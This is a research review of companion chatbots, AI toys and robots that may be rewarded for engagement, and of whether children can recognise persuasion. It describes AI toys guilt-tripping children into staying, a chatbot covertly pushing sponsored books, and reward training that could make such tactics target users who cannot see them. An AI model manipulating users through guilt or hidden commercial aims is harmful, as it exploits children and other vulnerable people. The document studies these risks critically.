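# Companion AI rewarded for attention, and users who cannot recognize persuasion

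## What is a companion rewarded for engagement, and what is persuasion knowledge?

A companion agent is a chatbot, toy or robot built to hold an ongoing, seemingly personal relationship with its user. Companies sell these products as friends, partners, tutors and playmates, and many of those companies have a commercial reason to want long and frequent conversations. This raises a concern about users who cannot tell when a product is steering them, especially young children but also adults with impaired judgment.

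In a hypothetical case, a six-year-old tells a talking toy that it is bedtime and says goodbye, and the toy replies that it will be lonely. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) found similar behavior when they tested four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. Two of the toys at times discouraged the tester from leaving.

The reply could be harmless. Children have long said that their dolls are sad, and a lonely toy may just be good material for pretend play. Judging the reply depends on whether it came from a scriptwriter, a language model imitating how characters in stories say goodbye, or a company that tuned the toy on records of which replies keep children talking. It also depends on whether the reply does keep a child there, whether a six-year-old can recognize it as an attempt to keep her playing rather than a feeling, and what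 she misses by staying longer.

### Chatbots, toys and robots

The most familiar companion agents are chatbots, apps that hold a conversation in text or speech. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reported that more than 100 AI companions were available by early 2025, including Character.AI and Replika, and warned that their design often encourages ongoing interaction. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) lists several features that distinguish companions from ordinary assistants. A companion can recall personal details, start a conversation itself, send "selfies", describe its emotions and receive virtual gifts that the user pays for. General-purpose chatbots increasingly offer some of these features too, so the two categories overlap.

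An AI toy puts a chatbot inside a stuffed animal, doll or small robot with a microphone and an internet connection. When the child speaks, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) generates a reply, which the toy plays aloud. According to Murray and colleagues, toys marketed for ages 3 to 12 run largely on the same technology as chatbots for adults. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that child-safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026, priced from $29 to $499. Many listings advertised the toys for three-year-olds but gave an age setting of 16 to 18 on the same page.

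Social robots also have a moving body, so they can turn toward a child, gesture or join in a game. Researchers studied how robots influence people well before language models could run them, often with a hidden person controlling the robot. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, point out that this "Wizard-of-Oz" method shows how people respond to a given behaviour, but not what behaviour an AI-driven robot would produce by itself.

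Psychologists have an older term, parasocial relationship, for a one-sided bond with a character or media figure. The term fits companion agents awkwardly because, unlike a cartoon character, they answer a child by name and can bring up yesterday's conversation.

Estimates of how many children use these products depend heavily on the survey question. The best-known figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for young people. Of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. But the question also counted ChatGPT or Claude when teenagers used them as companions, and Robb, who co-wrote the study, told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots. In an earlier survey by the same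 nonprofit, cited by Firmino and Vosloo, only 15 percent of teenagers turned to generative AI for companionship.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) includes children as young as 9 but covers AI in general. Of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 surveyed in March 2026, 67 percent had used a chatbot, as had 58 percent of those aged 9 to 12. Among the children who used any AI, 37 percent had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Yet only 5 percent of all the children would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person, compared with 14 percent of those who often felt lonely. So the 72 percent probably reflects curiosity more than attachment, with a much smaller and lonelier group relying on these products as confidants.

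The figures for younger children come from parents, who may not know whether their children use chatbots. *Dangers posed by AI-powered toys* (Branch, 2025) cites a Pew survey in which one in ten parents said their 5- to 12-year-old used AI chatbots. That is hard to reconcile with the 58 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds who reported using them themselves a few months later, even though Pew's range includes younger children.

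Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) found that nearly half of parents had bought an AI toy or considered buying one. Most had only considered it, since the share who had bought one was 15 percent among parents of children up to age 8, according to Klein (2026), *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*. A British poll found that half of children aged 16 and under owned an AI toy or learning device, but that count included smart tablets, according to The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026).

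### Engagement, reward and policy

Engagement is how much someone uses a product, measured by how long their sessions last, how many messages they send, and whether they come back the next day. Nearly every company with an app tracks such numbers, but training an AI system on them goes further.

A learning system is trained to maximise a number called its reward. Engineers choose what the number measures. Training makes behaviour more frequent when a high reward follows it and rarer when a low one does. The result is a policy, the system's rule for choosing what to do or say in each situation. Nobody writes this rule out. In a language model it is spread across billions of numerical settings, and developers learn what it is largely by watching what the system does.

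The company that makes the bedtime toy might train it by rewarding each reply according to how many minutes of conversation follow. Over many thousands of goodnights, some replies would wish the child sweet dreams, some would ask a question, and a few would mention being lonely. If children who hear the lonely reply tend to stay longer, training makes that reply more common. No employee has to decide that the toy should make children feel guilty, since the reward depends only on the length of the conversation.

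Collecting real conversations for every adjustment would be slow, so developers often add a reward model, a second model that predicts how much reward a reply would get. A companion's reward model might predict how likely the user is to write back. Developers train the reward model on past conversations, then use its predictions to train the companion or to choose among several candidate replies.

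An agent can also plead for company without having been trained on a reward for engagement. A designer can write "be sad when the child leaves" into the toy's instructions, and a model trained on novels and chat logs has learned from many reluctant goodbyes. That makes product tests hard to interpret. In the tests behind Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a soft toy called Bondu sent several follow-up messages when a tester, using an account with a stated age of six, ignored it. The organisation concluded that bonding features in such toys exist to increase engagement. Its evidence was the toys' behaviour, the parental controls and the privacy policies, which is good evidence of what the toys do but much weaker evidence of what reward, if any, their makers trained them on.

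### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

Whether the lonely reply works on a child depends partly on what the child knows about persuasion. The standard account of this knowledge comes from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Vonschallen and colleagues define persuasion broadly, as creating or modifying emotions, thoughts or behaviour, so it covers much more than advertising.

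The model has two parties, a persuader and a target. (Friestad and Wright call the persuader the "agent", but this report keeps that word for companion agents.) The target draws on knowledge of the persuader, the topic, and persuasion itself. An adult buying a used car knows that the dealer profits from the sale, has some idea what cars cost, and recognizes the claim that another buyer is on the way as a sales tactic. The dealer knows about cars and sales tactics, and has been assessing the customer.

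Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows about attempts to persuade and how to respond to them. The course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* divide it into beliefs about the persuader's goals and one's own, which tactics exist, what thoughts or feelings they work through, and how effective and fair they are. Research on children also distinguishes selling intent, the aim of getting someone to buy something, from persuasive intent, the aim of changing what someone thinks, feels or wants. Children grasp persuasive intent later. A child who has learned only that advertisements are meant to get people to buy things can't apply that knowledge to the toy at bedtime, because the toy isn't selling anything at that moment.

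A key idea in the model is what Friestad and Wright call the change-of-meaning principle. Once a person recognises an action as a tactic, it means something different to them and they respond differently. For example, a customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment on a coat until they remember that the assistant works on commission. They may then discount the compliment or think less of the assistant, but they may still buy the coat. In this model, coping means deciding what to do about an attempt at persuasion, which can include going along with it.

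Van Reijmersdal, Boerman and colleagues (2016) stress in *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* that people use their persuasion knowledge only when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. This is why disclosure is used, meaning a notice that tells the user that something is advertising or that the speaker is an AI. The researchers also distinguish understanding that a message aims to persuade from being critical of it. A teenager can know that a company paid to put its sneakers in a television programme and still want the sneakers just as much.

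The model fits a talking toy imperfectly. Vonschallen and colleagues note that Friestad and Wright had human persuaders in mind and did not account for persuaders that can adapt their own personality or retrieve large amounts of information. The knowledge gap is also wider than at a car dealer's. The toy's memory may hold the child's name, fears and favourite dinosaur, while the child knows almost nothing about the company that made it.

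A child may not realize who is persuading her, because the business behind the toy, rather than the toy itself, gains when she stays. To see the toy's lonely reply as a tactic, she would have to think about that business at the moment when it is most natural to think that a friend is sad. If a human friend gave the same reply, she would usually be right to think the friend was sad.

### Persuasion and manipulation

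A toy that talks a child into brushing her teeth has persuaded her, and few parents would mind. Manipulation is the objectionable kind of influence. It works, roughly, by bypassing a person's judgment, but scholars disagree about what that involves.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about online platforms in 2019, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator exploits a weakness in how a person makes decisions, without the person's awareness. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation, whether or not the influence is hidden.

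A guilt trip can count as manipulation under one definition but not the other. Suppose an adult's companion app responds to a goodbye with a line about loneliness. The adult thinks "it's doing that again", feels bad, and stays ten minutes anyway. The influence is hard to call hidden, because the adult saw the tactic. But it can still count as manipulation on Sunstein's account, because it worked through guilt rather than through any reason for staying. For a six-year-old, the definitions will usually agree, because she neither sees the tactic nor weighs it. They still differ over remedies. A notice that the child really understood would cure the wrong if it lies in hiding the influence, but might not if it lies in bypassing reflection, because guilt might sway her just as much after she understood the notice.

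Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat manipulation as something a person does on purpose, but a trained policy may produce the lonely reply without anyone at the company intending it. One answer is that a company is responsible for the predictable effects of the reward it chooses. Another is to judge the effects instead of the intention, since effects can at least be measured.

### The concern as a chain of claims

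The worry about companion agents and users who cannot recognise persuasion consists of four claims. Any of them could be false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. **Companies reward companion agents for engagement.** Training records and developers' own technical papers can settle this. The behaviour of a finished product mostly cannot.
2. **Some influence tactics raise engagement.** The way to find out is to give some users a reply that contains the tactic and others a plain one, at random, and compare how long they stay. Pleading might just as well irritate people into leaving.
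3. **Some users cannot see the tactic.** Researchers can ask children, or adults with impaired judgment, what they think a reply is for. They also need to check that people who do see the tactic respond differently, since otherwise the blindness makes no practical difference.
4. **The agent therefore comes to use the tactic on those users, to their cost.** This takes evidence about what trained agents do with different users, and about what happens to the users afterwards.

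The "therefore" in the last claim leaves a gap, because the claim could be true in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker version, an agent might learn one habit and use it on everybody, and adults would see through the lonely reply while children would not. In the stronger version, it might learn to plead only with the users who stay when it pleads. That requires a signal in the conversation that identifies those users, such as a childish voice or a history of staying, and a tactic that earns more reward with users who don't recognize it. The stronger version is more troubling and would be harder to catch, since an adult tester might never see the plea.

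Longer use also has to be shown to cause harm. Ten more minutes with a toy is not in itself harmful, and may benefit a bored child. Lost sleep, neglected friends or money spent would count as harm. Common Sense Media found AI toys that are promoted as always-available companions but limit free use to 30 hours a month. Parents of an attached child must then choose between paying for a subscription and upsetting the child. However, the company pays for the computing time each reply uses, so one that charges a flat fee has some reason to want children to subscribe but use the toy less.

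## When do children come to recognize persuasion, and does recognizing it protect them?

Researchers have studied for decades whether children can tell that someone is trying to influence them, but nearly always in the context of advertising. Advertising is easier to recognize as persuasion than a toy saying at bedtime that it is lonely, because a commercial names a product and has a beginning and an end. A child who cannot work out what a commercial is for will probably not work out why the toy says this, and even a child who understands commercials well may not.

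Psychologists usually describe four steps. A child first learns to tell an advertisement from the programme around it. She then understands that the advertiser wants to sell something (selling intent), and later that the advertiser does this by changing what people think and want (persuasive intent). Finally, she learns to use this knowledge while watching an advertisement, without an adult prompting her.

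### Telling an advertisement from a programme

Most children can tell television commercials from programmes by about five. In 1981 Butter and colleagues showed preschoolers a children's programme with four commercials, and 70 percent of the 4-year-olds and 90 percent of the 5-year-olds picked out all four. Children can do this without understanding advertising, because commercials are shorter than programmes and look and sound different.

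Without those cues, children recognize advertisements at a later age. When Ali, Blades and colleagues showed children mock web pages in 2009, 6-year-olds found about a quarter of the advertisements, 8-year-olds about half, and 10- and 12-year-olds about three-quarters.

Advergames, which are video games built around a brand, are also hard for children to recognize as advertising. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) reviews 38 articles published since 2010, most of them about food. In one Korean study it covers, fewer than half of 7- to 11-year-olds recognized a coffee chain's advergame as advertising. In an Australian experiment with 156 children aged 7 to 12, 80 percent were aware of advertising after they watched a video advertisement, the format most like a television commercial, to earn a reward in a game. The figure was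 60 percent for an advergame and 31 percent for a banner.

### Selling intent and persuasive intent

Children are usually said to begin understanding that advertising is meant to sell at seven or eight. They understand that it is meant to persuade later, but studies differ widely on how much later. An Australian team showed a McDonald's television commercial to 594 children aged 4 to 12. More of them understood its selling intent than its persuasive intent, and even among 11- and 12-year-olds, only 40 percent understood the persuasive intent. When a Belgian team put a promotion for a games console inside a cartoon film, only 1 percent of 7- to 9-year-olds and 12 percent of 10- to 12-year-olds understood its persuasive intent. Four of the studies that Packer and colleagues reviewed compared the two kinds of understanding directly. In all four, children understood selling intent better, though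 only two tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

Some of this variation comes from how researchers ask. Young children may know more than they can put into words, so in 1980 Donohue and colleagues let 2- to 6-year-olds answer by pointing. After a cereal commercial, the children chose which of two pictures showed what it was meant to get them to do, and about 80 percent chose the one of a mother and child buying cereal. Macklin repeated the task in 1985 with four pictures, and about 80 percent of 3- to 5-year-olds got it wrong. A child guessing between two pictures will be right half the time, so the first result overstates how many children understood. Still, preschoolers may have a vague idea of what a commercial is for well before they can explain it.

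Questionnaires for older children have a different weakness, because the question can supply the answer. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2020) asked whether a video was made "to make people buy" a brand of fish sticks, and counted a yes as understanding selling intent. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents' Knowledge* (van Reijmersdal and van Dam, 2020) asked nearly the same question about a soft drink, but counted a yes as understanding persuasive intent. The children in the fish-stick study also agreed more readily with the persuasive-intent questions than with the selling-intent ones (averages of 3.65 and 3.08 out of 6), which reverses the usual order. This is probably because it's easier to agree that a video was made so that people would like fish sticks than so that children would ask their parents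 for them. A reported age for understanding "persuasive intent" therefore means little without the wording of the question.

Children's understanding of persuasion tends to grow with age. Among the studies in the review that compared age groups, it rose with age in eight, did not differ in four and fell in one. But most of these studies included no children older than 12, and none shows a specific age after which children understand persuasion.

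The medium matters at least as much. In a study of 940 children aged 6 to 14, those who saw a television commercial for a chocolate cereal showed more persuasion knowledge than those who played the cereal's advergame, but the players liked the brand more afterward. British children aged 6 to 10 understood television advertising better than sponsorship or product placement in films and games. An Austrian study found that children more absorbed in an advergame were less likely to identify its commercial content. A conversation with a companion agent is more like the game than the commercial, because the child takes part in it and nothing separates the influence from the fun.

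### The abilities behind each step

Children need little more than perception and memory to pick out a commercial. To understand that it is meant to sell something, they have to think of someone off screen who wants something.

Understanding persuasive intent draws on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and want. By four or five, most children can say that another person believes something false. To understand persuasion, a child must also see that the advertiser wants them to believe a cereal is exciting so that they will want it. Children usually manage this kind of nested thought a few years later. Lapierre (2015) studied the link between theory of mind and understanding persuasion in 79 American children aged 6 to 9, and found that age alone did not predict how well they understood selling or persuasive intent. This is consistent with age being only a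 proxy for more specific abilities, but a study this small, with such a narrow age range, could easily miss an effect of age.

Recognizing persuasion is even harder with the bedtime toy, because the child would have to think of the company behind it and also doubt that the toy is sad.

Children need executive control to use what they know about advertising at the right moment. Executive control includes the abilities to direct attention and to hold back a first response, which is called inhibitory control. A child who is enjoying a video has to stop, remember what she knows about advertising and apply it while still following the video. Hoek (2020) found that inhibitory control plays an important role in countering the effects of advertising. Boerman and van Reijmersdal describe children of 8 to 12 as "cued processors", who have some of this knowledge but need an outside prompt to recall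 it.

Adolescents can still be vulnerable to persuasion. According to van Reijmersdal and van Dam, reasoning ability grows steadily and levels off by the middle of adolescence, while emotional responses develop faster and can override it. Young adolescents also take online influencers as role models, which gives them a reason not to question too closely why a favourite influencer is praising a drink.

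### Does understanding protect?

It seems obvious that a child who sees through an advertisement will be less swayed by it. The evidence for this is surprisingly poor.

Packer and colleagues were able to combine nine experiments on attitudes. Advertising for unhealthy products made young people like the brand or product more, by 0.40 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.64), compared with no advertisement or a neutral one. The effect appeared in both children up to 12 and teenagers. Its size varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any single advertisement.

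That result shows only that advertising works on children, not whether understanding persuasion weakens the effect. The review has just seven studies on that question. In five of them, children who understood persuasion better liked the product no less. The first exception was a Belgian experiment with 11- to 14-year-olds, where children without persuasion knowledge came to like a brand of ice lolly more than children with that knowledge did. In the second, an Australian study, understanding persuasive intent was associated with a weaker preference for an advertised cookie, but only among children who already knew that the snack was unhealthy.

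Five out of seven is suggestive, but these are not strong studies. Packer and colleagues had some concern about bias in six of them. The seventh, which had a low risk of bias, tested 13- to 18-year-olds with a pizza advergame and found that recognizing the game's commercial purpose made no difference to how they felt about the brand. Across the whole review, 10 of the 26 randomized experiments had a low risk of bias, 13 raised some concerns and 3 had a high risk. Of the 13 non-randomized experiments, 2 had a low risk and 11 a moderate one.

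Researchers who only measure how much children understand also can't rule out that those who understand more differ in other ways, such as seeing more advertising. And a study that finds no protective effect may have been too small to detect one. Still, the seven studies give good reason not to assume that understanding persuasion protects children, which is awkward for regulators who stop protecting children from advertising at 12. Packer and colleagues go further and argue that reducing exposure is likely to work better than disclosures or lessons. They may be right, but their review left out experiments on both, so their argument rests on other evidence.

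Understanding persuasion might not be enough to protect children, because a child can know what an advertisement is for without being critical of it. Research on advertising literacy, the part of persuasion knowledge that concerns advertising, calls knowing an advertisement's purpose "conceptual knowledge" and being critical of it "attitudinal knowledge".

Under the food marketing defence model, which Harris, Brownell and Bargh proposed in 2009, a person needs the ability and motivation to resist marketing, as well as awareness and understanding of it. *It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos* (Coates, Hardman and colleagues, 2020) describes a ten-year-old girl who ate an apple very slowly during food videos so that it lasted until the end. She was motivated to resist, but the researchers doubted her ability because the video still led her to eat. She was the only one of the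 24 children in the study to report such a trick.

### Experiments with disclosures

A disclosure experiment avoids part of the design problem by randomly assigning which children get the information. In Boerman and van Reijmersdal's experiment, 112 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 watched three and a half minutes of video in which a popular vlogger, Enzo Knol, prepared fish sticks with his girlfriend and repeatedly called them healthy. Some of the children first saw a full-screen notice for ten seconds, explaining that the brand was paying him to advertise. Only 48 percent of the children who saw the notice could correctly recall what it said, so the researchers analysed that group separately.

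| Average score from 1 to 6, except brand recall | No disclosure (50 children) | Disclosure not recalled (30) | Disclosure recalled (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized advertising | 3.55 | 4.08 | 5.13 |
| Understood selling intent | 2.66 | 2.94 | 3.92 |
| Understood persuasive intent | 3.31 | 3.44 | 4.46 |
| Liked the brand | 4.45 | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Wanted fish sticks for dinner | 3.54 | 3.23 | 3.39 |
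| Remembered the brand | 55.8% | 66.7% | 92.9% |

The children who took in the notice learned a good deal from it. It had no detectable overall effect on how much they liked the brand or wanted the product, and it made them far more likely to remember the brand's name, which an advertiser would want.

A closer analysis shows some resistance. The children who recalled the notice understood the selling intent better, and children who understood it better wanted fish sticks less. The researchers estimate that this better understanding lowered desire by 0.70 points. Other influences evidently increased desire, since the overall difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant.

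The result most relevant to companion agents is that children with a strong parasocial bond to Enzo Knol could understand that he was selling to them and think no worse of the brand. The researchers measured the bond with questions such as whether the children wanted to be like him and whether they would be sorry if he stopped making videos. Understanding the selling intent lowered children's opinion of the brand by an estimated 0.99 points when the bond was weak, 0.63 when it was moderate, and 0.06 when it was strong, which is indistinguishable from zero.

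This is one small study with one vlogger, and 60 percent of the children never or almost never watched him, so few were devoted fans. The children who recalled the notice were self-selected and probably more attentive, though the same pattern appeared in a weaker form when the researchers compared everyone who saw the notice with everyone who didn't. The bond affected how children rated the brand, but not whether they wanted fish sticks for dinner. The finding is still worrying for a product whose whole purpose is to build a bond.

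The wording of the notice matters among adolescents. Van Reijmersdal and van Dam showed 406 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 16 a YouTuber's video of tips for an easier life, three of which involved Fanta. One group saw a line saying that he was paid to promote the drink. A second group saw the same line plus the words "to make you like Fanta", and a third saw no notice.

The plain notice did not help the younger pupils. Their understanding of persuasive intent averaged 3.18 out of 6 with no notice, 3.15 with the plain notice and 3.90 with a notice that spelled out the intent. The older pupils averaged 2.86, 3.73 and 3.98, so most of their improvement came with the plain notice. The paper gives the age groups as 12–14 and 15–16 in some places and 12–13 and 14–16 in others, but the average ages, 12.9 and 14.4, fit the second grouping. Oddly, the younger pupils recognized the advertising more often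 than the older ones when there was no notice.

Neither notice changed how much the pupils intended to buy Fanta. The plain notice made older pupils more critical of the advertising, which in turn lowered their opinion of the drink and the YouTuber, but the estimated effects were under 0.04 points on a six-point scale. Pupils who were critical of the advertising liked the brand less, but those who understood the advertising were hardly more critical of it than those who didn't. This suggests that the protection fails between understanding advertising and becoming critical of it.

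If that is the missing link, a warning might work better if it targets the attitude directly. *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses* compares a warning that an advertisement is trying to sell something with a warning that it may be manipulative. The researchers expected the second warning to work by giving children the unpleasant feeling of being treated unfairly. According to van Reijmersdal and van Dam's summary, it made 8- to 12-year-olds more critical, and they then wanted the product less. Disclosures can also fail badly. Packer and colleagues cite an experiment in which children who saw food marketing with a disclosure ate more of the marketed snack than a control group did.

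### The case that children already recognize it

Coates and colleagues argue that the older view, that children under 12 can't call on persuasion knowledge, may be out of date. They cite interview research in which children aged 9 to 11 recognized digital marketing. One such study, *From persuasive messages to tactics*, drew on 12 focus groups with 60 children of that age.

The 24 ten- and eleven-year-olds whom Coates and colleagues interviewed in Liverpool were shrewd. After watching a YouTuber's paid video celebrating "World Nutella Day", they explained that the company was buying access to his millions of subscribers, and that a competition to win a jar would make viewers think of getting one. One girl suspected that he ate the spread with fruit to make it look healthy.

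But the interviewer had told the children beforehand that the video contained marketing, then showed them only the marketing segment and asked about each technique in turn. Children don't have those cues when they watch alone, as Coates and colleagues acknowledge. The children were also less sceptical of their own favourites, who they felt sure gave honest opinions, so they were least suspicious of the people they watch most. The interviews are good evidence that many children of this age know about these techniques, but much weaker evidence that they use that knowledge.

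A study in Lahore comes closer to the case of the bedtime toy because it tested an emotional plea. *Mind the Dark* (Khan, Daud and Shahid, 2025) showed pop-ups from the game *Dragon City* to 147 pupils in grades 3 to 7. In one, a caged dragon wept, and the player could free it by buying gems with real money. When asked what they would do, 54 of the 147 pupils chose to buy. The share was highest in grade 4 (16 of 27) and lowest in grade 7 (5 of 23). In grade 3, 9 of the 28 children didn't know what to do.

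After a short lecture on such tricks, hardly any child still chose to buy. That result is encouraging but uncertain, because the children had just heard from an adult that these offers were traps, no comparison group went without the lecture, the figures for one grade don't add up, and nobody spent real money. The study does show that before the lecture, more than a third of these children were ready to pay to stop a cartoon dragon crying. Khan and colleagues also noticed that the children readily spotted outright scams and called anyone unpleasant online a "hacker". They had no category for a legal product that manipulates them, which is what a pleading toy would be.

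### Do children recognize influence by a chatbot?

Hardly anyone has tested this. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of children using language-model chatbots. They sorted the outcomes into five themes, such as forming social ties with the chatbot and treating it as both friend and machine, but none of the themes was recognizing persuasion. Most of the studies were short and used educational chatbots, and few included children under six, the group that AI toys are sold to.

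Two related studies leave open whether children can recognize persuasion by a companion AI. In *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), 21 children aged 6 to 11 practised finding mistakes in an AI system's output, which is a different skill from noticing that a reply is meant to keep them talking. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and experts identified manipulative bonding in companion conversations. Some objected to affirming lines such as "you are just like me", which they saw as drawing users into unhealthy attachment. The study reported what adults noticed, and it is still unknown whether a thirteen-year-old would notice the same line.

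In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) had 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 read two conversations in which a chatbot comforts a student whose classmates ignored their ideas. One chatbot used warm, personal language ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). The other was kind but more matter-of-fact, and mentioned that AI has no feelings. The adolescents rated the warm chatbot as more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64 out of 5) and felt closer to it (3.62 against 2.83). Those who preferred it had poorer relationships with family and friends than the others, and more stress and anxiety.

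The style that builds a bond also builds trust, and it appeals most to young people who are already struggling. If bonds with chatbots work like the bond with Enzo Knol, understanding persuasion would protect these users least. This is a guess, because the adolescents only read the conversations and nobody asked them whether the warm lines had a purpose.

Experiments with adults give some idea of how hard it is to recognize and resist persuasion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22 percent chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61 percent did, and only 22 percent of its users reported noticing any bias. Adding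 a warning and "Sponsored" labels to the chatbot lowered the share choosing a sponsored book to 56 percent, a drop too small to be statistically significant. Adults evidently don't have enough persuasion knowledge to deal with such a chatbot, and children would face it with even less.

Companies have begun to place labelled advertisements in chatbots. As of May 2026, ChatGPT could show them below its replies to users on its free and cheapest plans, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). A child who can tell a commercial from a programme has some chance of recognizing an advertisement that sits apart from the conversation, but that skill doesn't help when the influence is in the reply itself.

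Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do can work better than just telling them it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 when they saw no notice, and a notice that it was an AI made no difference. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's stance, its method and its instruction to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Van Reijmersdal and van Dam similarly found that their younger pupils needed to be told the intent of advertising, not just that it was advertising. For the adults, though, the information affected their opinions as well as their understanding. No one has yet tried such a notice with children.

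Such a notice would also be harder to write for a companion agent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their chatbot's instructions because they had written them. If a toy pleads at bedtime because training on engagement made pleading more common, there may be no such instruction, and the notice would then have to describe what the company rewarded.

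## How far can robots and talking toys sway children?

Most research on children and persuasion is about messages that stay the same whatever the child does, such as commercials and sponsored videos. A companion agent is in the room with the child, answers her and takes turns in a game. Experiments with robots and talking dolls come closer to that situation, although in most of them the machine followed a script or a hidden operator spoke through it.

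### Three robots and a line test

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The answer was easy to see, but each participant sat with a group of people working for Asch, who all named the same wrong line on 12 of the 18 trials. On those trials, participants gave the same wrong answer 32 percent of the time, though a quarter of them never did. Psychologists call this conformity, changing one's answer to match other people's.

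Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the test with robots. They randomly assigned 60 adults to take it alone, with three people who were in on the experiment, or with three robots. The robots were Naos, humanoids 58 centimetres tall, and they sat around the table with the participant. On each trial, every robot looked at the screen, waited about a second and spoke its answer in its own voice, sometimes glancing at the participant afterwards. The participant always answered last, out loud.

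The researchers then ran the test with 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in Plymouth, England. Twenty-one children took it alone and 22 took it with the robots. As in Asch's version, the test had 12 critical trials and 6 neutral ones. The robots answered correctly on the neutral trials.

| Correct answers on critical trials | Alone | With three robots | With three people |
|---|---|---|---|
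| Adults (20 in each group) | 99% | 97.5% | 85% |
| Children (21 alone, 22 with robots) | 87% | 75% | not tested |

The children's percentages come from the University of Plymouth, and the adults' follow from the test statistics in the paper. Adults yielded to people but not detectably to robots, while children did yield to robots. On the neutral trials, children with robots did no worse than children alone, so the robots had not simply distracted them.

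Adults seem to have resisted because they thought little of the robots' abilities. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they told the researchers afterwards that they had assumed the robots were malfunctioning or not advanced enough to get the answer right. Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, thought the robots were "too small, too toylike" to influence them. The adults doubted the robots' competence rather than their motives, which matters for the argument about persuasion knowledge. They might not have had this defence against a machine they considered reliable.

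*Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) reports an experiment in which 40 Swedish high-school students, with an average age of almost 18, discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a robot that gave reasons for its answers. The robot argued for the right answer six times and the wrong one twice. The researchers estimated from an earlier test how each student would have done without the robot. By that estimate, the robot swayed 75 percent of the students, improving their answers when it was right and worsening them when it was wrong.

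Students with more experience of language models followed the robot more, especially on the two questions where it was wrong, so familiarity with AI didn't protect them. On questions where the robot was right, students agreed with it 94 percent of the time when it sounded certain and 71 percent when it sounded unsure. The researchers didn't vary its certainty on the questions where it was wrong, so these figures don't show that sounding certain helps a robot mislead students.

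### What the 74 percent means

The best-known number from the line test is 74 percent. When children got a critical trial wrong, their answer matched the robots' 74 percent of the time. People often misread this figure. In *Science News*, for example, Bower wrote that the children agreed with three-quarters of the robots' unanimous wrong answers, which would have meant that their judgment had more or less collapsed.

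The 22 children gave 264 answers on critical trials. The paper's statistics imply that about 65 of these were wrong, and that 48 of those wrong answers matched the robots'. The children therefore gave the same wrong answer as the robots on 18 percent of critical trials, and answered about three-quarters of the trials correctly.

Even 18 percent overstates the robots' influence, because children also made mistakes when they were alone. At the error rate of children tested alone, the 22 children tested with robots would have made about 36 errors. Each trial offered two wrong lines, so if a mistaken child was equally likely to pick either one, about 18 of those errors would have matched the robots' answer by chance. The children made 48 errors that matched and 17 that did not, close to the 18 expected. The robots therefore caused roughly 30 extra wrong answers, or one for every nine critical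 trials. Adults tested with other people gave the same wrong answer as the people around them on 12 percent of critical trials and would have made almost no mistakes alone, so the children gave in to robots about as often as the adults gave in to people.

That comparison doesn't show whether robots sway children more or less than other children do. Vollmer and colleagues did not test children alongside child actors, because it is hard to get several children to play the part convincingly. They list this and the small samples as limitations. The 48 echoed answers may have come from most of the 22 children or from a few who followed the robots repeatedly.

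The adult experimenter also introduced the robots, called them by name and made eye contact with them just as with the child, so a child might have gone along with the robots out of respect for the adult. Vollmer and colleagues reply that robots usually belong to somebody, and may pass on their owner's social pressure in ordinary life too. That is a fair point about a robot in a classroom, but it applies less clearly to a toy in a bedroom, where the adult who gave it to the child may disagree with what it says.

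Two other features make the test a poor match for a companion agent. Asch found that conformity dropped sharply if even one member of the group disagreed with the rest, and a toy is usually on its own. Some of the comparisons were also probably hard for the children, who got 13 percent of the critical trials wrong when alone. It is fairly sensible for a child who can't tell which line is longer to go along with three others who seem sure.

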